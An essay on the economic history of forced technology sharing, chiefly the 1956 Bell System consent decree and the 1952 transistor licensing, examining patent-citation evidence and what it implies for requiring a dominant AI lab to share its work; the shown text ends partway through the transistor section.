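# Does Forcing a Dominant Lab to Share Its Technology Speed Up or Slow Down a Field? The Historical Evidence and Its Bearing on AI Safety

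## What is claimed, and how it can be tested

Forced diffusion is action by a state or court, or a credible threat of action, that makes a dominant firm's technology available to others. The United States has tried it several times since the Second World War. It made the telephone company AT&T license its patents in 1956 and broke the company up in 1984. In 1969, while facing an antitrust suit, IBM announced that it would sell software separately from its computers. Economists have since measured what happened to invention after some of these episodes. A few companies now train the most capable artificial intelligence models, and the economists' results bear on the current question of whether the field would move faster or slower if a government made the leading lab share its technology.

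One answer is that it would move slower. The concentration claim, as a name for this view, holds that a field advances faster when its dominant lab keeps its results to itself than when it must share them. A dominant lab is the research organisation, or small group of them, that produces a large share of a field's leading work. The argument for the claim has three premises:

1. The dominant lab's research depends on exclusivity. It spends heavily because it expects to be the only one to profit from the results.
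2. Forced sharing takes away some of that profit, so the lab does less research.
3. What everyone else gains from the shared technology does not make up for the research that the lab no longer does.

The U.S. Supreme Court has endorsed the link between exclusivity and investment. *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004) concerned whether a local telephone company broke antitrust law by giving rivals poor access to its network. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the Court that the chance to charge monopoly prices, at least for a while, "induces risk taking that produces innovation and economic growth". He added that making a firm share the source of its advantage "may lessen the incentive for the monopolist, the rival, or both to invest". A rival that can rent the leader's network at a regulated price has less reason to build its own, so forced sharing could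 in principle reduce investment by both firms. However, the Court said only that this "may" happen, offered no measurements, and was considering telephone networks rather than research results.

A former U.S. Department of Justice official went further in testimony at one of the department's hearings. The official had helped carry out the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which required local telephone companies to lease parts of their networks to competitors at wholesale rates, and came to think that forced sharing does the most damage where it can "chill investment in the next disruptive technology". If so, the concentration claim should hold best in fast-moving fields. But this is one practitioner's judgement, based largely on experience with one law.

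The Court and the official could both be right about incentives and the concentration claim could still be false, because whether others make up the loss is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a lab makes 100 of a field's 300 inventions a year, and that forced sharing cuts its output by a fifth. The field loses 20 inventions. The other inventors, who make 200, need to raise their output by only 10% to cover the loss. More generally, if the lab produces a share *s* of the field's inventions and its output falls by a fraction *d*, the others must raise theirs by

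*s* × *d* / (1 − *s*)

for the field to break even. With a lab that makes 80% of the inventions, the same one-fifth cut means that the others have to grow by 80%. So the claim gets more plausible the more dominant the lab is, and one should be careful about carrying a result from a field where the leader held a modest share to a field where it holds nearly everything. The formula also treats all inventions as equal, which they are not.

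### Speed, gap and breadth

People who say that concentrated development outpaces diffusion may be making a speed claim, which is that concentration produces faster progress. Or they may be making a gap claim, which is that the frontier (the field's most advanced technology) moves ahead faster than everyone else can catch up.

The gap claim can be true even if the speed claim is false. Suppose the leader improves by 10 points a year on some scale and its followers by 6, so the gap widens by 4 points a year. If sharing would have let all of them improve by 12, concentration has widened the gap and slowed progress. Alternatively, sharing might hold everyone to 7, which would stop the gap from growing but slow the frontier. A widening lead is therefore not evidence, by itself, that secrecy speeds up progress. The historical cases mainly test the speed claim. The economists who studied them compared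 how much invention took place with the intervention and how much would have taken place without it. They mostly did not measure how far Bell's competitors trailed Bell.

"Faster progress" is ambiguous too, because a field can get broader while its frontier barely moves. A firm that puts transistors into hearing aids, for example, adds to follow-on innovation (new inventions that build on earlier ones) without making a better transistor. Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022), in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, try to measure breadth separately from volume. The patent office sorts inventions into groups and then into narrow subgroups, and they count how many subgroups receive at least one patent in a given year. The group for data switching networks, for instance, has separate subgroups for bus, loop and star networks, so a hundred patents spread over many designs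 would score higher than a hundred on bus networks alone. Neither this count nor the total number of patents measures how good the best network was. Most of the historical evidence is about the volume and breadth of inventing, so a reader who cares about the frontier has to make the further inference that more people building on a technology will eventually advance its frontier.

### The Bell System, and what there is to share

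Much of the best evidence comes from a single company, the Bell System, which was the American telephone monopoly. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) describes its structure in 1956. AT&T was the holding company. Its operating companies ran the telephone service and had 98% of the country's long-distance facilities and 85% of the local ones. They bought all their equipment from another AT&T subsidiary, Western Electric, which therefore had more than 90% of the market for telecommunications equipment. Western Electric built on the research of Bell Labs, which employed 6,000 people in 1950, a third of them scientists and engineers. Bell Labs produced the transistor, information theory and the solar cell within about seven years of one another. From 1940 to 1970 the Bell System filed about 540 patents a year, which was about 1% of the American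 total and a much larger share in its own specialities.

A government that wants to spread such a company's technology can try to spread three different things, and the results differ for each.

The most obvious thing a lab can be forced to share is legal permission, the right to use an invention without risking a lawsuit. A state can grant this permission by signing an agreement, as the United States did for Bell's patents in the 1956 settlement.

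Know-how is harder to hand over. An engineer with a licence and the full text of a patent may still fail to make the invention work, because much of what the inventors know is tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn from one another rather than from documents. Spreading it takes training, visits or staff moves, and usually some cooperation from the firm that has it.

A licensee also needs access to customers. In the late 1950s, a small manufacturer could have a free licence to Bell's telephone patents and the skill to build a better telephone, but almost nobody to sell it to. Nearly every buyer of telephone equipment in the country was a Bell operating company, and those companies bought from Western Electric. Selling directly to households wouldn't have helped, because, as Watzinger and colleagues note, the operating companies refused to connect any telephone that Western Electric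 had not made.

Economists call this foreclosure, which means keeping rivals from customers or essential inputs by controlling a neighbouring stage of the business. *A Primer on Foreclosure* (Rey and Tirole, 2006) calls an input essential only if those shut out cannot cheaply duplicate it. Its examples include a harbour, a local telephone network and a computer operating system. Foreclosure can also be partial. When the big airlines owned the computer systems that travel agents used to book flights, those systems included smaller airlines' flights but displayed them poorly, and most agents did not scroll far.

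Bell is a good case for separating the effect of permission to use patents from the effect of access to customers. Watzinger and colleagues estimate that 42% of Bell's patents belonged to the telephone industry, where Bell controlled the buyers. The other 58% had their main use in industries where Bell sold nothing, partly because of its wartime work and partly because Bell Labs did so much basic science. We can therefore compare what the same kind of permission did in both settings.

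### Patents, citations and decrees

According to the United States patent office (USPTO), a patent gives inventors the right to stop others from making or selling their invention, but not the right to make or sell it themselves. Patents now last up to 20 years from the application; in Bell's time they lasted 17 years from the grant. In exchange, the inventor must describe clearly how to make and use the invention, and the office publishes the description. Compulsory licensing is an order to let others use one's patents, free or for a reasonable fee. One should expect only limited effects from it, because it gives others permission to use the invention but the written description was already public.

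Economists also measure follow-on innovation by counting patent citations, since a new patent has to cite the earlier patents it builds on. They can still use this measure after an owner loses the power to exclude others, because inventors who used Bell's patents for free still had to cite them. Watzinger and colleagues leave out Bell's citations of its own patents because they want to know what other companies did. They acknowledge that the measure has some noise, because patent examiners also add citations, sometimes to patents the inventor may never have read.

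The orders in these cases mostly came as consent decrees, court-approved settlements in which a firm accepts obligations and the case ends without a verdict. *Commitment Decisions in Antitrust Cases* (2016), a United States government note to the OECD, explains the modern procedure. The Justice Department negotiates terms with the firm and files them in a federal court, where the judge checks that they fall within the public interest but does not substitute a different remedy. The department then monitors compliance, and the court can punish violations as contempt. Such decrees go back to 1906, but the rules requiring public comment date only from 1974, well after the Bell decree of 1956. Because the terms are negotiated, decrees are harder to use as evidence: a firm will bargain to give up whatever it can best spare. If its research then holds up well, that may show only that it chose its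 concessions well.

### Comparing with what would have happened

Nobody can observe the same field in the same years with and without a decree. Researchers usually address this with difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group. In a hypothetical case, a court orders a lab to license 100 of its patents. Other companies cited those patents 200 times in the year before the order and 300 times in the year after. For comparison, a researcher picks 100 patents from other firms with the same age, technology and number of earlier citations.

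| | Citations before | Citations after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed patents | 200 | 300 | +100 |
| Comparison patents | 200 | 240 | +40 |

The licensed patents gained 100 citations, but the comparison patents gained 40 without any order, so the estimated effect of the order is 100 − 40 = 60 citations. Without the order, the licensed patents would presumably have reached 240 citations, so the order raised the number by 60/240, or 25%. A simple before-and-after comparison would give 50%.

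The word "presumably" matters there because the method depends on an assumption. *Difference-in-Differences for Policy Evaluation* (2022) explains that the method assumes the treated group, if left alone, would have changed as the untreated group did, which economists call the parallel trends assumption. *Life Sequence Transformer* (2025) recounts the best-known application, in which David Card and Alan Krueger used fast-food jobs in Pennsylvania to estimate what would have happened to such jobs in New Jersey if that state had not raised its minimum wage in 1992. It adds that researchers often debate the assumption and rarely validate it.

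With patents, the comparison can go wrong in at least two ways. First, the government may have picked the lab's patents because they were about to become important, in which case their citations would have risen sharply anyway. Watzinger and colleagues guard against this by using only Bell patents from before 1949, the year the lawsuit began, and by checking that these and the comparison patents gained citations at the same pace until 1954. Second, inventors may switch from comparison patents to licensed ones because the licensed ones are now free. Each citation that moves adds one to the top row of the example and takes one from the bottom row. If 20 citations moved, they would inflate the estimate by 40, and the true count of new follow-on inventions would be 20, not 60. A larger comparison group reduces this problem. The Bell study has about fifteen comparison patents for each Bell patent,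 and Watzinger and colleagues report that switching does not explain their result.

Citations by other companies show what others gained, but not whether that gain exceeded the loss, because they leave out the dominant lab's own output. For the 1984 breakup, Watzinger and Schnitzer therefore count all patents by American inventors, including Bell's, in 232 technology groups where Bell had been active, and compare them with 6,144 neighbouring groups where it had not. Total patents are a much closer measure of what the concentration claim is about.

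### What patent counts miss

Many inventions are never patented. In *Innovation without Patents*, Moser (2012) examined more than 8,000 British and American exhibits at world's fairs between 1851 and 1915. Of the British exhibits in 1851, 89% had no patent. Moser found that patenting varied most by industry, with inventors patenting where competitors could take a product apart and copy it, and relying on secrecy where secrecy worked. Bell also kept an invention secret. According to Watzinger and Schnitzer, Clarence Hickman built an answering machine at Bell Labs in 1934, but AT&T's management neither patented nor sold it because they feared that customers who worried about recordings would use the telephone less. Patent counts omit that machine. They also omit much software, because the law does not allow patents on abstract ideas and because firms can keep their code secret or rely on copyright.

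Researchers can partly correct patent counts for quality, for example by looking only at the patents that later inventors cite most, but they can't correct them for social value. An invention must be new, useful and not obvious to be patented, and a vaccine, a slot machine and a device that never sold each add one to the count.

The biggest problem with using patent counts to study forced sharing is that the policy may change how readily firms patent as well as how much they invent. A firm that must license its patents for free has less reason to file them and more reason to keep secrets. Its patent count could then fall even if it does as much research as before, and a researcher who looked only at patents would mistake this for a decline in research. New entrants might file more patents to protect themselves from larger competitors, which would make the gain in invention look larger than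 it is. Watzinger and Schnitzer check their patent counts against research spending for this reason.

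## Permission to use patents: the Bell decree of 1956 and similar cases

The Justice Department sued AT&T and Western Electric in January 1949 because it wanted competition in telephone equipment. It asked the court to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split it into three manufacturers, to make AT&T buy its equipment by competitive bidding, and to make Bell license its patents to everyone for a reasonable fee. Seven years later the department settled for patent licensing. Bell stayed intact, and its operating companies kept buying from Western Electric. Critics thought this a poor bargain, but because little else changed, the case helps show what permission to use patents does by itself.

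### What Bell gave up

The decree is dated 24 January 1956, and Western Electric later reprinted it in a book about its business. Its central clause ordered Bell to license its patents to anyone who applied in writing. Licences for existing patents were free. Watzinger and colleagues count 7,820 of these, or 1.3% of all American patents in force, across 266 of the patent office's technology classes. For later patents, Bell could charge a reasonable royalty. If the two sides could not agree on a royalty within 90 days, either could ask the court to set one, and Bell had to show that the figure it wanted was reasonable. Applicants were still using this procedure decades later. Judge Biunno (1981), in *United States v. Western Elec. Co., Inc.*, mentions one who had recently asked the court for terms on Bell's modem patents.

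Three large companies, General Electric, Westinghouse and the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), still had to pay for licences unless they let Bell use their own patents free. They had exchanged patent rights with Bell since 1932 under contracts known as the B-2 agreements. *IBM, AT&T Agree to Release Patents* (1956), in the trade magazine Broadcasting Telecasting, reported the Justice Department's charge that these agreements divided electronics among the four firms, with telephones going to AT&T, radio and television to RCA, and power equipment to General Electric and Westinghouse.

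Even when a licence was free, Bell could require the applicant to license its own patents back for a reasonable royalty, if they covered equipment useful in telephone service. This applied to future patents as well as existing ones. The condition would have mattered little to a maker of car parts, but a company that hoped to build better telephone equipment than Western Electric could be required to let Western Electric use its improvements.

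The decree also covered some know-how. American licensees could request, for a reasonable charge, the manufacturing drawings and specifications of equipment that Western Electric made for Bell. This right did not extend to foreign companies or to American companies under foreign control.

Finally, Bell had to leave every other line of business. AT&T could offer only communications services at publicly regulated prices, and Western Electric could make only the kinds of equipment that Bell companies used, apart from government work and a few other products such as the artificial larynx. According to Broadcasting Telecasting, Bell had to sell a subsidiary called Westrex, which made sound-recording equipment for films and had sales of $16 million in 1955. So a company that used Bell's patents to make record players did not have to worry that Bell would start making them too.

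These terms were close to what Bell had offered, though AT&T's president, Cleo Craig, called them "severe". Watzinger and colleagues recount that Attorney General Herbert Brownell had invited the company to suggest concessions that would cause it "no real injury". In mid-1954, with the Defense Department lobbying for it, Bell sent back a list whose only major concession was to license its patents. AT&T's shares had gained about 11% on comparable companies that year as the outline of a deal emerged, and they barely moved in response to the decree itself. Stanley Barnes, who ran the antitrust division and signed the decree for the government, had said in 1954 that a licensing policy would be "only good window dressing", because Western Electric's position was already too strong for rivals to catch up. A House subcommittee later called the decree "devoid of merit".

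Bell could also manage without exclusive rights to the patents. A federal investigation in the 1930s found that it owned or controlled 9,255 patents and used the inventions in only 4,225 of them. So the evidence concerns a kind of sharing that the dominant lab had selected as one that would do it little harm.

### The size of the effect

Most of the figures here come from the 2017 working paper by Watzinger and colleagues. They try to match each of the 4,731 Bell patents that predate the lawsuit with patents from other owners that came out in the same year, in the same technology class, and had exactly the same number of citations up to 1949. They find matches for 4,533 Bell patents, which gives them 70,180 comparison patents. Because some Bell patents have many more matches than others, they weight the comparison patents to give both groups the same mix of ages, technologies and earlier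 citations.

They then compare yearly citations from 1949 to 1954 with those from 1955 to 1960, stopping in 1960 because the average Bell patent in the sample expired that year.

In the earlier period a comparison patent received 0.183 citations a year from other companies, and a Bell patent received 0.004 fewer. Patents attract fewer citations as they age, and between the two periods the comparison patents' rate fell by 0.064. If Bell's patents had aged in the same way, each would have received

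0.183 − 0.004 − 0.064 = 0.115 citations a year.

They actually received 0.135, which is 0.020 more. Dividing the extra by the expected number gives

0.020 / 0.115 ≈ 17%.

So citations to Bell's patents did not go up after the decree. They went down more slowly than they would have done.

The estimate has a standard error of 0.006, so the data are compatible with about 0.008 to 0.032 extra citations, or roughly 7% to 28%. An earlier draft by the same team, *Antitrust, Patents, and Cumulative Innovation*, put the increase at 7%. Describing the effect as positive and moderate is safer than citing 17%.

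The effect was small in absolute terms. If it was the same for all 7,820 patents, the decree produced about 940 extra citations over six years (0.020 × 7,820 × 6), or about one for every eight patents that Bell released.

Watzinger and colleagues also put a money value on these citations. Other economists had estimated the value of patents from how a company's share price moved when its patent came out, and the team used the average for each technology and year. This gives $121,000 a year for each released patent, or $5.7 billion over the six years in present-day dollars. The American Economic Association's *Antitrust and innovation* (2021), a summary of the 2020 journal version, gives $5.8 billion. Both figures are upper bounds, because they assume that none of the extra citing inventions would have existed without the Bell patent they cite. Suppose an engineer would have built a measuring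 instrument anyway with another circuit, but chose Bell's because it was free. The calculation counts the instrument's full value as a gain from the decree, when the real gain was only the difference between the two circuits. Share prices also measure the value only of patents owned by publicly traded companies, and most of the extra citations came from much smaller inventors.

### Who gained, and where

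Young, small companies and inventors made about a third of all citations to Bell's patents but accounted for about 70% of the increase. Watzinger and colleagues put companies and inventors in this group if they had filed their first patent less than ten years before citing Bell and had fewer than ten patents before 1949. The group's citations rose by 32%, while everyone else's rose by only 6%, which is too little to distinguish from no change. Much of the gain came from companies and individuals who had never patented before.

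The paper does the same calculation for several other groups, but mostly reports the results as extra citations per patent. A group that rarely cited Bell before can't add many citations even if it responds strongly, so the table gives percentages, calculated from the paper's coefficients in the same way as the 17%. The coefficients are rounded, so the figures in the smaller rows are rough.

| Who cited Bell's patents | Expected citations per patent a year | Extra citations | Increase | Distinguishable from zero? |
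|---|---|---|---|---|
| All other companies | 0.115 | 0.020 | 17% | yes |
| Young and small | 0.044 | 0.014 | 32% | yes |
| Older or larger | 0.101 | 0.006 | 6% | no |
| Young and small, outside telephony | 0.035 | 0.011 | 31% | yes |
| Young and small, in telephony | 0.009 | 0.003 | 33% | no |
| No Bell licence before the decree | 0.089 | 0.016 | 18% | yes |
| Bell licence before the decree | 0.025 | 0.004 | 16% | no |
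| Exempt from the decree | 0.010 | 0.002 | 20% | no |
| Foreign companies | 0.030 | 0.000 | 0% | no |

The best-known result of the study is that the decree did not increase innovation in the telephone industry, the one it was supposed to open up. Watzinger and colleagues sort the citing patents into 26 groups by how likely a patent in the same technology class is to end up in telephone equipment, then repeat the main estimate for each group. Almost all the extra citations come from patents with little connection to telephones, in fields such as measuring instruments, audio and video equipment, and motor vehicles. Watzinger and colleagues kept this conclusion in the 2020 journal version, where they report a lasting increase in innovation, but only outside telecommunications.

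Their explanation is foreclosure. A witness before Congress made the same point at the time, calling it "rather a useless thing" to have the patent without the market. They also consider whether telephone technology had run out of promising ideas. That seems unlikely, because Bell's telephone patents received at least as many citations as its other patents when Bell's citations of its own work are included.

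This account is persuasive, but two things complicate it. First, the condition about licensing patents back to Bell applied specifically to telephone equipment, so even a company with customers had less to gain from inventing there. Foreclosure and the licence-back condition would both have held down telephone inventions, and the citation data can't separate their effects. Second, the table shows that among young and small inventors, citations from telephone patents rose by about a third, the same as citations from other patents, although the number is so small that the rise in telephone citations could easily be chance. The study therefore gives good evidence that most of the gain happened outside telephony, but weaker evidence that small inventors inside telephony did not respond at all.

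### Could something else explain the increase?

The timing is the best evidence that Bell's patents would not have become more useful without the decree. Bell's patents and the comparison patents kept pace until 1954, diverged, and then came back together around 1960. The team had matched the patents by year of publication, so both groups expired at the same time. After that, anybody could use either kind free of charge, and Bell's patents lost their advantage. If a boom in Bell's fields had caused the gap, it would have had to end in the same year by coincidence.

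The start of the gap fits the decree less well, because the working paper puts it in 1955, the year before the decree. Watzinger and colleagues reply that people could see the decree coming. Bell had proposed licensing in mid-1954, and the *New York Times* reported on the negotiations in May 1955. Bell certainly expected it. From early 1955 its pending applications took unusually long to become patents, presumably because patents issued after the cut-off date would still earn royalties. It is harder to believe that small outside inventors heard about the talks, invented something and filed for a patent, all within 1955. The American Economic Association's summary of the journal version dates the start of the gap to 1956, which mostly removes the problem.

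Another check uses companies that the decree left out. If Bell's technology was becoming more valuable for some unrelated reason, General Electric, Westinghouse and RCA should also have cited it more often, even though they gained no new rights. Watzinger and colleagues add a fourth company, International Telephone and Telegraph, which already pooled its patents with Bell. They find no effect for the four companies, which together made 12% of all citations to Bell's patents, and argue that this share was large enough for an effect to be detectable.

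The exempt companies' citations may have risen by as large a percentage as everybody else's. The estimated increase for this group is 0.002 citations per patent, or about 17%. Citations also rose about as much among companies that already held a Bell licence (16%) as among those without one (18%). The estimates for these smaller groups are imprecise, so they neither show nor rule out that the exempt companies responded to something other than the decree. The case that the decree caused the increase therefore has to rest mainly on the timing.

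Foreign companies are the exception. Their estimated increase is zero, and the estimate is precise enough to make a 17% increase unlikely. They could get the licences free like anyone else, but they had no right to Bell's drawings and specifications. Permission may have been of little use without that technical information, or foreign companies may have sold mostly abroad, where Bell's American patents did not apply.

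Some other explanations have less support. IBM signed its own decree in the same week as Bell and agreed to license its patents, so that decree could have caused part of the increase. But when Watzinger and colleagues drop every citing patent that belongs to IBM or RCA, or that also cites an IBM or RCA patent, the estimate stays at 0.020. Leaving out Bell's computer-related patents makes it slightly larger. They also check whether the increase came from researchers who left Bell in the 1950s to join or start other companies, and who might have taken their old projects with them. Citations by former Bell inventors and their collaborators fell after the decree, and the whole increase came from people with no connection to Bell.

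A more basic objection is that Bell's licences were already cheap. Before 1956 it charged between 1% and 6% of the product's selling price, and less if the applicant had patents to offer in exchange. It seems odd that removing such a small fee would bring in many new inventors. Watzinger and colleagues think the obstacle was bargaining, not price. Bell preferred to trade patents for patents, and a start-up had none to trade. After the decree, a start-up only had to apply. This fits the large response from small inventors. But one would then also expect a clearly weaker response from companies that already had licences, and the data do not show one in percentage terms.

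Citations are an imperfect measure of invention. A company that had been using a Bell circuit without a licence may have avoided citing Bell's patent so as not to draw attention to that use. Once the patent was free, the company no longer had this reason to avoid citing it. Some of the increase in citations could therefore reflect more open acknowledgement of Bell's work rather than more invention. The study does not test for this directly, although counting all patents, whether or not they cite Bell, would avoid the problem.

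### Did fields with released patents grow by 25%?

Watzinger and colleagues count the patents that companies other than Bell applied for in each of 6,276 narrow technology subclasses, 1,209 of which contained at least one released Bell patent. They conclude that the decree raised patenting in the affected subclasses by about 25% between 1955 and 1960, by 38% among young and small companies and 18% among others. Patenting continued to grow faster in those subclasses after the Bell patents expired.

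This figure is more impressive than the 17%, but it depends heavily on a choice about how to compare. The affected subclasses were much busier than the others to begin with:

| Average applications per subclass a year | 1949–1954 | 1955–1960 | Change | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a released Bell patent | 2.17 | 2.69 | +0.52 | 24% |
| With a released Bell patent | 9.67 | 12.69 | +3.02 | 31% |

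The team assumes that without the decree, both kinds of subclass would have gained the same *number* of applications, 0.52 a year. The affected subclasses would then have reached 10.19 applications, so the extra 2.5 is a rise of about 25%. But one could equally assume that both kinds would have grown by the same *percentage*. The affected subclasses would then have grown from 9.67 applications to about 12.0 without the decree, and the effect shrinks to about 6%. This rough calculation leaves out the team's statistical controls, but it shows how much of the 25% comes from comparing large subclasses with small ones. The 17% estimate does not have this problem, because the matched patents started from nearly the same level.

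The timing also fits the decree less closely, because patenting begins to rise in 1953, two years before citations do. Watzinger and colleagues connect this earlier rise with the transistor, which Bell had begun to license by then, and they show that it does not depend on computer patents. But Bell Labs chose these fields because they looked promising, and promising fields tend to grow anyway. The earlier draft put the increase at 17%. The long-run evidence points in the same direction as the citations, but its estimate of the size of the increase is not very reliable.

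### Other patents that lost their force

The federal court in New Jersey that issued the Bell decree had made a similar order in *United States v. General Electric Co* (1953), which required General Electric to give up its existing patents on lamps and lamp parts to the public. Economists have studied several other cases where patents stopped blocking people, and their results range from no effect to an increase of 50%.

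The closest parallel comes from the First World War. Under the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, the United States government confiscated German companies' American patents and offered them to American firms. According to the Cato Institute's *Does Compulsory Licensing Discourage Invention*, the authorities took 4,706 patents and licensed 1,246, mostly between 1919 and 1922. Any genuine American company could apply for a licence, which was non-exclusive and carried a royalty. In *Compulsory Licensing*, Moser and Voena (2012) examined nearly 130,000 chemical inventions, comparing patenting by Americans in fields where the government had issued licences with patenting in other chemical fields. They found that licensing raised American invention by 20%.

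That is close to the Bell figure, even though the licences were not free, which is another hint that access to a licence matters more than its price. But the two numbers measure different things. German companies were ahead of American ones in chemistry, so the 20% partly measures how fast American firms caught up, which could happen without any advance in the most sophisticated chemistry. American firms also chose which patents to license, presumably in fields where they already planned to do research, so some of the increase might have happened anyway.

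Court cases give the largest estimate. Watzinger and colleagues compare their result with that of Alberto Galasso and Mark Schankerman, who in *Patents and Cumulative Innovation* (2015) found that citations to a patent rose by 50% after a court invalidated it. Because weak patents may differ from strong ones in other ways, Galasso and Schankerman used the random assignment of judges, some of whom invalidate patents more readily than others, to isolate the effect of invalidation. The increase came from small companies that built on the patents of large ones, which matches the pattern at Bell.

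The effect is three times as large in the court study because every patent there stood in the way of someone who thought it worth the cost of a lawsuit. The Bell decree released all of Bell's patents, including thousands on inventions that Bell had never used. The same tendency appears among Bell's own patents. Those that had already been cited gained about 20%, and those that had not gained about 14%. So 50% is a reasonable guess for a patent known to block somebody, but a poor one for a whole portfolio.

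At the other extreme, Bhaven Sampat and Heidi Williams, in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-on Innovation?* (2015), found that patents on human genes had no effect on later research. They compared genes whose patent applications succeeded with genes whose applications failed, and researchers did as much follow-on work on the patented genes as on the others. Releasing a patent does not help anyone if the patent was not holding anyone back. Much genetic research takes place in universities, where scientists may pay little attention to patents and patent owners have little to gain from suing them. A start-up that wanted to sell a product with a Bell circuit in it was more exposed to a lawsuit.

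Several results fall between these extremes and resemble Bell's. Watzinger and colleagues cite work on biotechnology and chemistry in which removing a patent changed follow-on innovation by 10% to 20%. In Europe, competitors can oppose a patent soon after it is granted. This is cheaper than a lawsuit, so a wider range of patents is challenged than in American courts. Fabian Gaessler, Dietmar Harhoff and colleagues used these proceedings in *Patents, Freedom to Operate, and Follow-on Innovation* (2025) and also found that, on average, others built more on a patent after it was invalidated.

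The high and low results differ mostly in whether the patent was stopping someone who could use the invention but had not managed to get a licence. The number of patents released is a bad guide to whether they were stopping anyone.

### Evidence of harm

None of these estimates includes harm to the owner's willingness to invent. In a 2008 draft of their paper, Moser and Voena worried that foreign inventors might stop bringing their technology to a country that threatens compulsory licensing. The country's one-time gain would then be followed by years of losses.

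Baten, Bianchi and Moser examined whether losing control of their American patents discouraged German companies from inventing. They found that invention in Germany rose by 28% in the fields where the United States had issued licences. They add that wartime demand had skewed the licensing towards fields with poorer prospects, which should have made an increase harder to find. One possible reason for the increase is that German companies had to come up with new products because they now faced American competitors who knew their old ones. But companies could reasonably regard the confiscation as an exceptional wartime measure, and they might respond differently to a government that took patents as a matter of policy.

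Patent pools, in which companies agree to share patents with one another, provide clearer evidence of harm. Ryan Lampe and Petra Moser, in *Patent Pools, Competition, and Innovation* (2016), studied pools that formed in American industries in the 1930s, when the government tolerated them, and found that patenting in the pooled technologies declined. Pools and the Bell decree both let companies use inventions patented by others, but they differ in who gets permission. Members of a pool are often competitors, and once each can use the others' patents, none gains much by inventing a better alternative. Outsiders may get nothing. The B-2 agreements were an arrangement of this sort, if the Justice Department was right that they kept four large companies out of one another's markets. The 1956 decree gave permission to anyone who asked, and most of those who responded had not been in a position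 to compete before.

In economic theory, compulsory licensing can either speed up or slow down innovation. Watzinger and colleagues draw on a model by Daron Acemoglu and Ufuk Akcigit in which the government makes every company license all its patents, present and future, for a fee. Companies that have fallen behind catch up, which increases innovation because close competitors have more reason to invest in research. But a leader also keeps its lead for a shorter time, so becoming the leader is worth less, which reduces innovation. Which effect is larger depends on details such as the fee.

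The Bell decree largely avoided the second effect. It applied to one company and freed only patents on inventions Bell had already made. Bell could still charge for later patents at about the same rates as before, and it had no sales to lose outside telephony. The start-ups that used its technology kept full patent protection for their own inventions, so they had as much reason as ever to try to become leaders. Bell's own follow-on work on the released patents declined, but by less than other companies' work increased. A later section covers Bell's research as a whole. An order to license all future inventions for free, in markets where the owner competes, would put much more of the owner's profit at risk, and the 1956 case is little guide to how a lab would respond to that.

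## Know-how: the transistor licences and training of 1952

Four years before the consent decree, Bell licensed the transistor to anyone who would pay a fixed fee and taught the licensees how to make it. This case is the best available evidence on how much sharing know-how adds to legal permission to use a technology.

A transistor switches and amplifies electric current. Earlier equipment did this with vacuum tubes, which were bulky and often burned out. John Bardeen, Walter Brattain and William Shockley invented the transistor at Bell Labs in 1947, and Bell announced it in the summer of 1948. The two main patents came out in 1950 and 1951, so by 1951 anyone could read how the device worked.

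### Why a written description may not be enough

Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, recalled in *The Role of Fairchild in Silicon Technology* (1998) that he learned to make transistors largely by making mistakes. In early 1956 he joined the California laboratory that Shockley, one of the transistor's inventors, had started after leaving Bell. The laboratory had Shockley in charge and the documents from a Bell conference on diffusion, a way of introducing impurities into hot silicon to give it the right electrical properties. But of the eight recruits who founded Fairchild Semiconductor in 1957, only Robert Noyce had worked with semiconductors before, and he had used germanium, not silicon.

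Fairchild had to build its own furnaces and grow its own silicon crystals because nobody sold suitable ones. Then its diffused silicon leaked current, as it had at Shockley's laboratory, and Moore could not work out why. Noyce suggested plating the back of the silicon wafer with nickel, which two Bell researchers had described in a paper as a cure for a different fault. Moore was reluctant to put a contaminant in a clean furnace but had run out of ideas. The plating worked, apparently because the molten metal absorbed stray impurities. Fairchild shipped its first hundred transistors in 1958, about two years after Moore had started with Bell's documents.

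Moore's group did learn a lot from those documents, and even the idea of using nickel came from a published paper. But it took someone working at the furnace with a leaking wafer to see how the paper could be used. A patent licence does not convey this kind of tacit knowledge.

### What Bell offered, and why

Bell held a first meeting in September 1951, mainly for people working on military uses. According to the National Research Council's *Securing the Future* (2003), visitors saw what transistors could do but could not yet make them. The second meeting, in April 1952, dealt with manufacturing. *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger, 2021) reports that over 100 people from almost 40 companies attended for nine days. More than 30 companies took licences, each paying a non-refundable $25,000 (about $245,000 today) as an advance on royalties.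 Bell set the royalty at 5% of the transistor's selling price and cut it to 2% in 1953. Hearing-aid makers paid no royalty, in honour of Alexander Graham Bell's work on such devices. Bell also published the symposium's contents in two volumes that engineers called "Ma Bell's cookbook".

No court had ordered Bell to share the transistor, and it was legally free to keep the technology to itself or charge whatever it could get. But it was still defending the 1949 lawsuit, which threatened to break it up. Historians cited by Nagler and colleagues think Bell's managers chose moderate, standard terms because high prices would have drawn attention to the company's market power.

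Langlois (2024), in *Memes and Myths of Antitrust*, argues that the lawsuit made little difference. Bell Labs was funded by a fee built into telephone charges, so it had little need for royalties. Bell also bought huge amounts of electrical equipment and would benefit if its suppliers improved the transistor. Langlois quotes Jack Morton, a Bell vice-president, who said in 1968 that "we couldn't make all the technical contributions".

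Both accounts are probably right. Engineers like Morton wanted to spread the transistor for technical reasons, and managers who might otherwise have held out for more money were worried about a lawsuit. Nobody can say what Bell would have charged without the lawsuit. The engineers' motive limits what we can learn from the case about forced sharing, because Bell stood to gain from teaching well. A lab that a court ordered to train its direct competitors would have every reason to teach them as little as the court would allow.

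### The jump in citations

Nagler and two colleagues use almost the same method as in their study of the 1956 decree, which they wrote with Thomas Fackler. They start from all the Bell patents of 20 researchers who helped develop the transistor and find matches for 72 of these patents, this time using citations before 1952. They then compare other companies' citations before the symposium with those from 1953 until the patents expired.

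Until 1952 the two groups of patents were cited at similar rates. Afterwards the comparison patents received about 0.148 citations a year each, and the transistor patents received 0.202 more than that, a difference of about 136%. The margin of error is wide, roughly 60% to 210%, but even the low end is far above the 17% increase that the same method gives for Bell's other patents after 1956. The effect amounts to about two extra citations per transistor patent over the rest of its life, or about 140 in total.

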